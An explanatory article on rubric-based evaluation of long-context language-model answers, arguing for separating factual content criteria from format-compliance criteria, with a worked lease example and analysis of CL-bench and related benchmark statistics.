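# Rubric-based grading of long-context answers: separating factual reasoning from compliance with instructions

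## What a rubric for a document task measures

Rubric-based grading is a way to evaluate a language model's answers to open-ended questions. A judge, either a person or a second language model, decides whether an answer meets each requirement on a written list, called a rubric. Researchers and companies use the method for long-context tasks, in which the model receives a long document and a question about it. People who set these tasks usually want both a correct account of what the document contains and a reply in the requested form. Graders commonly include both kinds of requirement in a rubric and add up the results into a single score.

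### The parts of a task

The input to a long-context task has three parts. The system instruction contains standing directions on how the model should behave, often from whoever deploys it. The document is the material the model works from. The request is the question, sometimes with its own directions. The judge grades the model's answer.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) built on this pattern. The parts of a task can differ greatly in length. In one task, the document compares economic systems, and the request, "which famous economists are mentioned?", is five words long. The system instruction is much longer. It forbids outside knowledge and requires headed sections, each with an explanation in exactly three bullet points.

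Documents in that benchmark average 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the longest is 32,000. Professional files can be far larger. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) contains 70 workplace requests about spreadsheet files that together hold 2.18 million filled cells. The median request has about 55 words, and 58 of the 70 never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so finding the evidence is part of the task.

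The discussion uses one invented example throughout. A company rents an office under a 60-page lease and is thinking of ending the lease early. It gives the lease to a model and asks when it must give notice and what leaving will cost. It also asks for exactly three bullet points, with a clause cited for each figure, at most 100 words, and no text outside the bullets.

The lease's main text sets a notice period of 90 days, but a late amendment replaces this with 180. Real models miss such changes. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on professional PDF files, including contracts, leases and deeds, and found that they quoted parts of deeds that later amendments had superseded. In legal documents, the clause that a model cited usually existed but did not govern the question.

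### The rubric and its judge

For GDP.pdf, Garre and colleagues rejected the simpler method of grading an answer by how closely its wording matches an expert's reference answer. They did so because an answer can list nearly the right companies in nearly the right words and still be wrong if a footnote disqualifies one of them. The same problem arises with the lease, where an answer that says "90 days" and one that says "180 days" may differ only in that number.

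Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, define a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". Rubrics vary in how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, while an analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality separately. An atomic rubric goes further and reduces each criterion to a minimal yes/no proposition, so that the judge decides whether the answer does something and not how well. GDP.pdf and GDP.xlsx both use yes/no criteria. (Teachers tend to use the word more narrowly. A school rubric normally describes several levels of quality for each criterion, and a plain yes/no list would count as a checklist.)

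A criterion, then, is a single requirement that an answer either meets or fails. The lease rubric has ten. The answer should:

1. state that the tenant must give 180 days' notice;
2. state that the fee for leaving early is four months' rent;
3. give the total as $50,000, at $12,500 a month;
4. give the sum still to pay as $40,000, after the $10,000 deposit;
5. state that notice must be in writing and go to the landlord's agent;
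6. make no claim that the lease does not support;
7. consist of exactly three bullet points;
8. cite a clause for each figure;
9. run to at most 100 words;
10. contain no text outside the bullets.

The GDP.xlsx rubrics have between 3 and 30 criteria, with an average of about 11. Of their 791 criteria, 357 require a particular fact or value, and 97 require every member of a set, such as all the tenancies whose rent will change. Another 72 prohibit any item that does not belong to the set, and 140 prohibit a specific error. A rubric needs some of these prohibitions because a model could otherwise earn credit by listing everything that might be relevant. A criterion can also require the answer to say that the document lacks some information. For example, one GDP.xlsx task asks for the codes that record arthritis, and a good answer has to mention that one of the forms has no such field.

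Benchmarks differ in what they give the judge. The GDP.pdf judge is a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which receives the criteria one at a time without the source document or the reference answer, so each criterion has to contain everything needed for a verdict. The GDP.xlsx judge receives all the criteria in one session, can open the workbook and run code to check a claim, and must write out its reasoning before each verdict. Either arrangement would work for most of the lease rubric. The exception is the ban on unsupported claims, because a judge without the lease cannot recognise an invented clause unless the rubric writer anticipated that clause and named it.

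That criterion rests on grounding. An answer is grounded when the supplied document supports it, regardless of what is true outside the document. Jacovi and colleagues count a response as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

Grounding an answer in a document is a different skill from recalling facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately and found that some models were much better at one than the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding and 30.7% on factual questions answered from memory. General knowledge can also conflict with the document. In one GDP.pdf task about drilling holes in a titanium alloy pipe, every model recommended brad-point bits. This is reasonable as general machining advice, but the attached document advises against those bits for that job. Similarly, if an answer about a lease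 includes a term that the lease lacks, the term is ungrounded even if most commercial leases contain it.

### Telling content from instructions

The first six criteria in the lease rubric are content criteria, and the last four are instruction criteria. A criterion is a content criterion if its verdict could change only when the facts stated in the answer change. If rewording or rearranging the same facts could change the verdict, it is an instruction criterion. "Facts" here means everything the answer asserts about the document or derives from it, whether true or false.

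Suppose an answer gives all the right figures in one long paragraph. Splitting the paragraph into three bullets would make the answer pass the criterion on the number of bullets, but wouldn't change its result on the criterion that the notice period is 180 days. An answer that gives the notice period as 90 days fails that second criterion however it is formatted.

The citation criterion belongs on the instruction side because it concerns only whether each figure has a citation beside it. Adding a clause number does make a small claim about where the figure comes from, but the answer's account of the notice and the cost is the same with or without it. Whether the cited clause is the right one is a question of content.

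The test follows a definition from *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts the rubric items of CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models must work from unfamiliar material. Under this definition, an item is about content if the verdict depends on which propositions the answer states. It is about "specification" if, for the same propositions, the verdict depends on whether the answer follows a local rule.

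Their example is a log of events. A requirement to identify event 4072 as the anomaly is about content, because any wording will do. A rule that the log must carry the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever a reserved event number is missing is about specification. An answer that correctly spots the gap but labels it `missing_id` fails because it doesn't use the required flag.

The logging rule is in the document but governs form, so a demand's position in the prompt does not determine whether it concerns form or content. Conversely, an instruction can produce a content criterion. Every task in FACTS Grounding includes an instruction to rely only on the supplied document. A judge can check this only by looking at what the answer states, and no change of format will make an outside claim supported. Under the test, the ban on unsupported claims is therefore a content criterion, like the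 notice period and the fee.

Some criteria are hard to classify with this test. One example from Zhong and colleagues is a required summary table of all anomalies with their timestamps, which demands both correct facts and a particular layout. They accepted a label only when a language model and a rule-based program agreed on it, which left 22.0% of the items ambiguous. Three PhD-level annotators then reviewed a random sample of 300 items, and their majority vote matched more than 90% of the unambiguous labels. This is good evidence that people can separate factual criteria from instruction-following ones in clear cases, but weaker evidence about rubrics in general, where someone still has to decide how to handle the ambiguous items.

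"Specification" is also a broader category than "instruction criterion" because it includes some completeness requirements, such as covering every item in a list. Under the fixed-facts test, completeness belongs to content, because an answer that omits an item states fewer facts.

### Two answers with the same score

Suppose two models attempt the lease task. Answer A has two paragraphs and 130 words. It gives the 180-day notice period, the fee of four months' rent, the total of $50,000 and the $40,000 left after the deposit. It explains that the tenant must write to the landlord's agent, cites a clause for every figure, and adds nothing that the lease does not support. It therefore meets all six content criteria, but it follows only one of the four instructions, the one about citations.

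Answer B looks like this:

> - The tenant must give the landlord's agent written notice at least 90 days before leaving (clause 22.1).
> - The fee is four months' rent, or $50,000 at $12,500 a month (clauses 4.1 and 22.3).
> - The landlord waives the fee if the tenant leaves for medical reasons.

Answer B follows all four instructions. It has three bullets and fewer than 50 words, and it cites an existing clause for each figure. But it meets three of the six content criteria, because it cites clause 22.1, which the amendment replaced, omits the deposit, and includes a medical waiver that isn't in the lease.

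The share of content criteria that an answer meets is its content score, and the share of instruction criteria is its compliance score. Many benchmarks report neither and use a flat score, which adds up all the criteria of either kind as independent items. With *K* criteria, and a verdict *g* of 1 or 0 on each, the formula is

flat score = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*.

Some versions weight the criteria. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, multiplies each verdict by an importance weight from an annotator and divides the sum by the total weight. With or without weights, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, the sum assumes that criteria contribute to the result independently and linearly. Meeting a given criterion therefore adds the same credit whatever else the answer gets right or wrong.

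For the unweighted lease rubric, the flat score equals (6 × content score + 4 × compliance score) / 10, so the balance between the two kinds depends on how many criteria of each kind the rubric's writer happened to include. Answer A scores (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.70, and Answer B scores (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 0.70. A blank page would score 0.40, because it makes no unsupported claim, stays under 100 words, has no text outside the bullets and contains no figure without a citation.

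The usual stricter alternative is the strict pass, which counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Garre and colleagues rank models this way in GDP.xlsx. Each of their rubrics requires at least one fact or complete set, so a blank answer cannot pass any task.

The two measures can differ widely on the same answers. Surge AI, the company behind both GDP benchmarks, reported each measure for an early round of GDP.pdf, in which GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but fully passed only 25% of the tasks. Long rubrics tend to produce a large gap. A model with an independent 77% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten about 7% of the time. Newer models have raised the share of tasks fully passed, though not by much. The best result on Surge AI's GDP.pdf leaderboard is now 35%, from GPT 6.1 Sol, and the best on GDP.xlsx is 38.3%, from Gemini 4 Argon.

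Neither lease answer is a strict pass.

| | Content score | Compliance score | Flat score | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6/6 | 1/4 | 0.70 | No |
| Answer B | 3/6 | 4/4 | 0.70 | No |

A tenant who relied on answer A would give notice in time and set aside the right sum, while one who relied on answer B would give notice 90 days late and might count on a waiver that does not exist. The two answers still get the same flat score and the same strict-pass result, though other ways of scoring would separate them.

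## Why content and compliance share one score, and what it hides

Many benchmark designers publish one score per model, for good reasons, even though a single score cannot distinguish between the two lease answers.

### The case for a single score

An answer with the right facts may still be useless to the person who asked for it if it is in the wrong form. Suppose the company in the lease example uses software to copy each of the three bullets in the model's reply into a field of a form. Answer A's two paragraphs are correct, but the software would leave the form blank. Similarly, in the event log described by Zhong and colleagues, monitoring software that searches for the required flag won't find a gap logged under another name.

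CL-bench, the benchmark whose criteria Zhong and colleagues sorted, includes such tasks. In one, Dou and colleagues give the model the manual for a drone delivery system and ask it to turn operators' requests into pseudocode (a structured outline of a program). An operator wants hazardous material delivered urgently in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function the manual doesn't list. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use it, but its alternative workflow left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination, so no operator could have flown the drone with it. The answer met two of the four criteria.

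The benchmark's purpose provides another argument for a single score. Dou and colleagues built CL-bench to measure "context learning", their term for learning new knowledge from supplied material and applying it. A manual or a rulebook contains rules on how to act and reply as well as facts, and a person who has learned it knows both. Tencent, the Chinese company that helped build the benchmark, makes the same point from a business angle in the model card for its language model *Hy3 preview*, which says that real tasks require a model to read long, messy material and follow complex rules. On this view, a model that omits a required flag has failed to learn part of the document, and a separate compliance score could make that failure look cosmetic.

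Zhong and colleagues found good support for this argument. They traced 95.5% of CL-bench's specification criteria to the task or its document, usually to an explicit statement of the rule, and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive. But a model could have inferred only 23.3% of the criteria from the user's request alone. For the rest, it had to find and understand a passage before it could comply. The argument is weaker for the lease task, where the user asks for three bullets and at most 100 words, because a model can follow those instructions without learning anything from the lease.

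There is also a practical reason. Leaderboards rank models, and a ranking needs one number. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, from a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its results from the public leaderboard and uses the share of tasks fully solved as its headline figure. Training often needs a single verdict too. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-CoT*, had strong models write reasoning and answers to questions about long texts, as training examples for smaller models. Their yes/no criteria cover facts, procedures, calculations and formatting. A judge checked each candidate against the whole rubric, and 21,297 of 24,163 candidates got through. The filter must either keep an example or discard it, so a combined verdict is convenient. (When a candidate failed, Jin and colleagues showed the strong model one of the failed criteria and let it try again, so they still had a use for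 the separate verdicts.)

This practical argument shows only that somebody needs one final number. Leaderboard designers can calculate a total from separate content and compliance scores, using whatever weights or gates they prefer, but nobody can recover the separate scores from the total. The other two arguments are good reasons to treat a broken format as a real failure, but not to leave the kind of failure unrecorded.

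### How CL-bench grades an answer

Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench in February 2026. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which are supplied materials such as manuals, legal codes and experimental data. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. Domain experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To stop models from answering from memory, the experts invented material (the legal system of a fictional country, for example), altered real material, or chose obscure and very recent sources. These precautions worked, since GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without the contexts.

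The experts also wrote 31,607 yes/no criteria, an average of 16.6 per task and up to 114 for a single task. These cover factual correctness, calculation, judgement, procedure, completeness and format. For example, one criterion requires the answer to give the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as stated in the supplied source. GPT-5.1 is the judge, and only a strict pass counts.

The public repository for Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* stores each rubric as a plain list of sentences. Every task has a subject category, but the individual criteria have no labels, so anyone who wants a content score first has to separate the content criteria from the compliance criteria.

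Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Scores had risen little by July 2026, when Tencent published a comparison with the full release of Hy3. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.8% and Hy3 solved 23.8%, according to *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology). That same month, Zhong and colleagues got GPT-5.1 to 28.14% with a special prompting method. Models released since then may do better. Hy3 also solved 17.0% of CL-bench Life, a companion test built from everyday messages, notes and activity records. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page lists 405 tasks and 5,348 criteria for this test, and the main result is again the share of tasks solved.

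A one-point difference on such a scale is weak evidence that one model is better than another. With 1,899 tasks and a score near 24%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about one point. The judge adds uncertainty, because under a strict pass one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole task. Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and that human annotators who checked its grading of 100 answers found it over 90% accurate. These rates are respectable, but they leave room for errors larger than the gaps between leading models.

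*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following in long conversations, shows how much scores can depend on the judge. Three judge models graded identical answers from 14 models. The average share of tasks passed was 68.1% when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 61.2% when GPT-5.5 was. The gaps between models also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, by 20.5 points when it was the judge and by 12.2 points when GPT-OSS was.

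### What the error table leaves open

Dou and colleagues went beyond the single score by sorting each model's failed answers by type of error. "Context ignored" means the answer neglected relevant material in the document, and "context misused" means it applied the material wrongly. One answer can contain several errors, so the error columns in each row add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Context ignored (% of failures) | Context misused (% of failures) | Format error (% of failures) | Refusal (% of failures) |
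|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 33.0 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 36.0 | 1.2 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 35.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 39.6 | 0.9 |
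| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 | 1.2 |

At least about a third of each model's failures involved a format error, so compliance is a substantial part of what the benchmark measures. The better models ignored the context less often than the weaker ones, but misused it about as often.

The error columns are shares of each model's failures, and weaker models fail more often, so converting them to shares of all tasks makes the models easier to compare. GPT-5.1 and o3 each made format errors on about 27% of tasks. GPT-5.1's lead of nearly six points therefore came from failing fewer tasks with the format intact (49% of all tasks, against 55% for o3). Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 47% of tasks with the format intact, slightly fewer than GPT-5.1, but it ranks lower because it made format errors on 32%. A reader who saw only the solving rates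 would conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 was a little worse at learning from documents.

The table doesn't show how often a model resembled Answer A, with its facts right and its form wrong. If every failed answer from GPT-5.1 contained at least one of the listed errors, the share that failed on format alone could be anything from zero to 35.3%. A single error may also fit two categories. When the document contains the formatting rule, an answer that breaks the rule has arguably ignored the context too.

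GPT-5.2 solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues had to examine its answers to find out why. They reported that the model repeatedly lost track of chains of cause and effect over long material and often broke constraints that the material stated explicitly. A developer would probably need different training to fix each fault, but either one would lower the solving rate in the same way.

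In medicine, *KlinikeBench* (2026) reports component scores alongside a strict pass rate. A model passes a task only if it reaches the correct diagnosis, takes every required clinical action and asks every required question. GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-codex have similar strict pass rates (3.9% and 3.6%), but GPT-4o diagnosed 66.4% of cases correctly and GPT-5.3-codex 84.4%. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but has a strict pass rate of only 29.4%, mainly because it completed the required actions in 44.1% of cases. These components don't correspond to content and form, but they show how much two models with similar strict pass rates can differ.

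Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem by dividing up the tasks. In *CLBench-V*, they argue that earlier context-learning benchmarks make it hard to see which aspect of using a context fails. Their own benchmark, which adds images to the contexts, has three levels: finding evidence, applying new information, and learning new rules or conclusions. The split revealed differences between models, with one leading on the first and third levels and another on the second. But it doesn't separate content from compliance. They placed all 96 tasks taken from CL-bench in the third level, where a wrong fact and a broken format can still produce the same failure.

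### Sorting the criteria after the fact

Zhong and colleagues sorted 31,592 criteria, 15 fewer than Dou and colleagues count. They used GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program as classifiers and required the two to agree. They classified 55.4% of the criteria as specification, 22.6% as content and the rest as ambiguous.

The rule-based program looks for phrases such as "must include" and "format as", references to a required structure, and signs that a criterion concerns behaviour more than facts. Because "must include" is also a natural way to ask for a fact, the program may apply the specification label too often. Requiring the two classifiers to agree limits this bias, as does the human audit mentioned earlier. But agreement can't remove a bias that both classifiers share, and the auditors worked from the same definitions.

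Zhong and colleagues then compared the labels with GPT-5.1's results. The model met 76.01% of all criteria but strictly passed only 22.55% of tasks. It missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks, and in 75.3% of these the missed criterion was a specification. When they removed the missed criterion from each of the 281 rubrics and had the model answer the tasks again in three runs, 99% of the tasks passed, which suggests that each had a single real obstacle. They concluded that most failures are near misses, and that models struggle with CL-bench largely because they fail to discover and apply local rules.

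### Are specifications the main obstacle?

Only 281 of GPT-5.1's roughly 1,471 failed tasks (19%) were near misses. If all of them had passed, the model would still have solved only about 37% of the benchmark. Its overall rate implies roughly 7,580 missed criteria, which leaves about 7,300 across the other 1,190 failed tasks. Those tasks missed an average of about six criteria out of 17 or so, too many for a single formatting slip to explain.

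The 75.3% figure should also be compared with a baseline. Specifications make up 71% of the criteria with a definite label, so they would account for most single misses even if both kinds were equally hard for the model. GPT-5.1 in fact met slightly more of the specifications (76.7%) than of the content criteria (73.4%). It missed about 4,080 specifications and 1,900 content criteria, so a missed criterion picked at random would be a specification 68% of the time, not far below the observed 75.3%.

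That baseline assumes the 281 single misses include no ambiguous criteria. If they include some, the random figure falls to about 54%, and specifications are clearly over-represented among the near misses. They may well be easy to overlook in an otherwise good answer. Either way, most of the 75.3% reflects how many specifications the rubrics contain. If the experts had written twice as many factual criteria for the same documents, the same answers could have suggested a different obstacle.

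The size of the specification class depends in turn on where Zhong and colleagues drew its boundary. They divided it into eight subtypes, which cover about 95% of it:

| Subtype of specification | Criteria | Share of specifications | Met by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation or edge case | 7,508 | 42.9% | 81.0% |
| Exclusion or forbidden item | 2,573 | 14.7% | 80.1% |
| Ordering or sequence | 2,205 | 12.6% | 68.4% |
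| Schema or structured output | 1,663 | 9.5% | 78.4% |
| Source grounding | 1,085 | 6.2% | 79.1% |
| Coverage or completeness | 805 | 4.6% | 65.9% |
| Exact phrase | 525 | 3.0% | 66.4% |
| Role, tone or style | 210 | 1.2% | 59.1% |

The largest subtype, "validation or edge case", could include both content and instruction criteria. The rule about `Sequence_Gap_Warning` prescribes wording for an unusual event, so it is an instruction criterion. The drone task also has an unusual case, a request for a function that doesn't exist. Requiring the answer to recognise that the function doesn't exist would be a content criterion under the fixed-facts test, because changing the wording or layout could not correct an answer that treats the function as real.

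Moving the whole subtype to the content side would go too far, but it shows how much the result depends on the label. Content would grow from 29% to 59% of the criteria with a definite label. GPT-5.1's pass rate on content would rise to 77.3%, and its rate on the remaining specifications would fall to 73.5%. The model would then look better at content than at following rules, the reverse of the published result.

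A narrower count points the same way. Four of the subtypes have names that refer fairly clearly to form: ordering, schema, exact phrase, and role or tone. They contain 4,603 criteria, about 15% of the benchmark, and GPT-5.1 met about 71% of them. This count may be too high, since the order of steps in a procedure is often a fact about the procedure. So the share of CL-bench that tests compliance in the narrow sense could be as low as 15%, or well above half if "specification" is the right category. The labels support the claim that the rubrics mix different demands, but they are too uncertain to establish which demand GPT-5.1 handles worse.

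If misses were independent, the chance of meeting all *n* criteria in a task would be *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of meeting each one. With *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 17, that is about 1%, far below the 22.55% that GPT-5.1 achieved. Part of the difference arises because rubrics vary in length, and short ones are much easier to pass in full. With the same *p*, the chance of passing a four-item rubric would be 33%.

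One comparison gets around this difficulty. The chance of missing exactly one criterion is *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected ratio of full passes to single misses is

*p* / (*n*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.76, independent misses would produce more near misses than full passes on every rubric with more than three criteria, and also overall unless most rubrics were very short. GPT-5.1 had about 428 full passes and 281 near misses, a ratio of 1.5, so its misses must cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others.

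Some clustering is unsurprising because some tasks are harder than others, but a single mistake can also fail several criteria. A model that misreads the lease and gives the fee as three months' rent will also get the total and the sum still to pay wrong, failing three of the six content criteria. The same can happen with compliance criteria. Answer A uses paragraphs, so it fails both the requirement for three bullets and the ban on text outside them. A flat score counts the first mistake three times and the second twice, only because of how the rubric's writer divided up the requirements.

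## Writing criteria that test content or an instruction, not both

Content is easiest to separate from instructions when rubric writers are dividing up the requirements, before any model has answered. Zhong and colleagues had to sort CL-bench's criteria after the fact, and about a fifth of them did not fit cleanly under either label. A writer who notices such a criterion while drafting can rewrite it.

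### From demands to criteria

The writer first lists every demand in the system instruction, the request and the document. The lease request contains two questions (when to give notice and what leaving costs) and four instructions about form. The list should also cover what the request only implies. For example, the company did not ask how to give notice, but the lease requires written notice to the landlord's agent, and notice given any other way may be invalid.

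A language model can draft the list of obligations. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the obligations in each CL-bench task before answering, without seeing the rubric. Its lists fully covered 62.5% of the specification criteria and 54.9% of the content criteria, and partly covered another 31.9% and 38.7%, respectively. Such a draft will probably touch on most of what matters, but a person has to complete a third or more of the entries.

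Next to each demand, the writer records where it comes from. Origin and kind are separate properties:

| | Stated in the request or system instruction | Found only in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Make no claim that the document does not support | The notice period is 180 days |
| Instruction | Use exactly three bullet points | Print `Sequence_Gap_Warning` when an event number is missing |

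Recording where each demand comes from helps to explain failures later. A model that ignores the three-bullet rule was given that rule in the request, while one that omits the flag may never have found the relevant page of the manual. A demand that comes from neither the request nor the manual is usually the writer's own preference. The writer should either drop it or add it to the request, so that models have a fair chance of meeting it.

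The writer then applies the fixed-facts test to each demand. Compound demands need to be split because they give no clear result. "Give the notice period in the first bullet, with its clause number" contains one content criterion (the period is 180 days) and two instruction criteria (the period is in the first bullet, and it has a clause number). The summary table of anomalies and timestamps, which Zhong and colleagues call ambiguous, can be split too. The anomalies and their times are content, and the table is an instruction.

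When a criterion is split in two, each part should be able to pass when the other fails. "The first bullet gives the notice period as 180 days" still tests both content and position, because an answer with the right period in the wrong bullet would fail it. "The first bullet gives a notice period, whether or not the period is right" tests only the position.

Each content criterion then needs the acceptable answers and the passage that supports them. For the notice period it might read:

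> The answer states that the tenant must give at least 180 days' notice. "Six months" is also acceptable. An answer that gives 90 days, or gives both periods without saying which applies, does not meet this criterion. Any wording or layout is acceptable. The 180-day period comes from the amendment that replaces clause 22.1.

A judge who has never seen the lease can apply this criterion, and a second person can check it against the lease. Accepting "six months" is a decision about the facts. Six calendar months always contain at least 181 days, so a tenant who relied on that answer would still give notice in time.

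Short examples inside a criterion seem to help a little. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, measured how well a model judge agreed with human graders on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding examples to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, probably because the rewriting changed their meaning and emphasis. Anyone who uses a model to revise a rubric should compare every new criterion with the original.

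The writer tags each criterion as content or instruction before reading any answers. Someone who knows which model failed which criterion may favour labels that support their preferred explanation, and in CL-bench, changing how one large group of criteria was treated was enough to reverse the finding. A second person then tags the same criteria, seeing the task but not the first set of tags.

The two should report how often they agree. Raw agreement can look high merely because most criteria are of one kind, so Cohen's kappa is a useful addition. It is

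κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each tag. Suppose one person tags six lease criteria as content and four as instructions, and the other differs only in calling the citation criterion content. They agree on nine of the ten. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.78. One disagreement moves the figure a lot when there are only ten criteria, so kappa is more informative across a whole benchmark. For a single rubric, it is more useful to discuss the disputed criterion and reword it.

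### Rulings on hard cases

**Citations.** As in the lease rubric, checking whether a citation is present tests instructions, and checking whether it is correct tests content. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in rubrics, also treats these as separate checks. Their results can differ in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that Google's research agent produced more citations than Perplexity's (111 compared with 31) but with lower accuracy (81% compared with 90%).

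Answer B's citation supports its figure, since clause 22.1 sets a notice period of 90 days, but the amendment has replaced that clause. A criterion for correct citations should therefore require the clause that is in force. Adding this criterion to the lease rubric would penalise Answer B twice for missing the amendment, so it is worth including only if a correct figure with the wrong clause would cause problems, for example for a lawyer who has to look up the clause.

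A criterion that checks whether the answer includes every fee in the lease tests content, because rewording the answer can't supply a fee it omits. If the user also wants each fee on its own line, a separate criterion tests that instruction.

**Required warnings.** Whether a criterion for a required warning tests content or an instruction depends on where the warning's substance comes from. "This is not legal advice" would be the same for any lease and contains no claim about this one, so a criterion requiring it tests an instruction. A warning that late notice would leave the tenant liable for more rent has to come from the lease, so a criterion requiring it tests content. If the system instruction also prescribes the wording of that warning, the writer needs two criteria, one for the content and one for the wording.

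In a procedure, the position of a step tells the reader when to do it, so an answer that puts "open the tank" before "close the valve" gives false directions if the valve must be closed first. To decide whether a criterion about order tests content or an instruction, the writer can imagine the steps in a jumbled list, each labelled with its correct number. If that answer would be acceptable, the criterion tests content. If the user wanted the steps printed in sequence, or wanted names in alphabetical order, it tests an instruction. The criterion should cover only the steps that the answer gives, so that an answer with a missing step doesn't also fail on order.

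A requirement to use an exact phrase is an instruction, because a paraphrase can state the same fact and still fail. In the event log, the content criterion is that the log reports the missing event number, in any words. The instruction criterion is that any report of a missing number uses `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A log with `missing_id` at the gap fails only the instruction criterion. A log with nothing at the gap fails the content criterion, and the instruction criterion does not apply because there is no report to label. If the instruction criterion had simply required the flag to appear, a model that overlooked the gap would have failed both criteria.

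A name or code that can't be paraphrased, such as a form number, is content. A request for a verbatim quotation needs a content criterion for choosing the right passage and an instruction criterion for copying it word for word.

"Use only the document" is a content criterion, even though it is phrased as an instruction. If the judge cannot see the source document, such as a lease, the writer should name the false claims that a model is likely to invent, such as a medical waiver, and forbid each one. The general ban should then cover "any other unsupported claim", so that one invention does not fail two criteria. Some system instructions also supply a sentence to use when the document lacks the answer. Recognising that the answer is missing is a matter of content, while using the supplied sentence is a matter of following instructions.

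**Rules found only in the document.** The fixed-facts test decides the tag for these rules, and the record of origins lists where each one appears. Some are easy to miss because the document only implies them. Zhong and colleagues traced 71.6% of specifications to an explicit statement, 21.1% to a validation procedure or template that implied the rule, and 2.8% to a worked example or repeated convention. For an implied rule, the writer should quote the template or example and ask the second person whether the rule follows from it.

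If a criterion can't be reworded as two criteria that can pass or fail separately, a third tag, "mixed", is better than forcing a choice between content and instruction following. One example is an instruction to leave out a topic. Sharma and colleagues classify this as instruction following, but it counts as content under the fixed-facts test because the verdict depends on what the answer states. A model that describes the forbidden topic accurately has understood the document but disobeyed the user, so a lower content score would be misleading. The same problem arises when the instruction is "Name only three of the twelve risks" and the answer names five.

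Mixed criteria, which test both content and an instruction, should not count toward either score. Their results should be reported separately, alongside the two scores. Splitting a criterion is better than tagging it as mixed, because failing a mixed criterion doesn't show which part the answer failed. If a large share of a rubric is mixed, the writer probably stopped splitting too early.

### How the division of criteria changes a ranking

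Answer A is written in paragraphs, so it fails two of the lease criteria: the requirement for three bullets and the ban on text outside them. Qi and colleagues suggest checking whether overlapping criteria give different information, and whether removing one would change what the rubric evaluates or only the points. The two lease criteria aren't complete duplicates, because an answer with an introductory line and three bullets would fail only the ban on outside text. But an answer with no bullets fails both, so the ban adds no information about it.

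The writer could merge the two into "the whole reply consists of exactly three bullet points". Another writer might go the other way, and divide the original bullet criterion into "uses bullet points" and "has exactly three of them". Neither change affects the answers, but each breaks the tie:

| Version of the rubric | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten criteria | 7/10 | 7/10 | Tie |
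| Bullet criterion and outside-text ban merged | 7/9 | 6/9 | A |
| Bullet criterion divided in two | 7/11 | 8/11 | B |

Separate scores are more stable here. The content scores stay at 6/6 and 3/6 in every version, and Answer B always gets full marks for compliance. Answer A's compliance score changes from 1/4 to 1/3 or 1/5, so rubric writers still need to look for overlaps within each kind of criterion.

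Splitting a criterion does not always change the ranking. The criterion on how to give notice combines two facts, that notice must be in writing and that it must go to the landlord's agent. Splitting it would give both answers 8/11, because each states both facts. The split would still be useful for grading an answer that stated only one.

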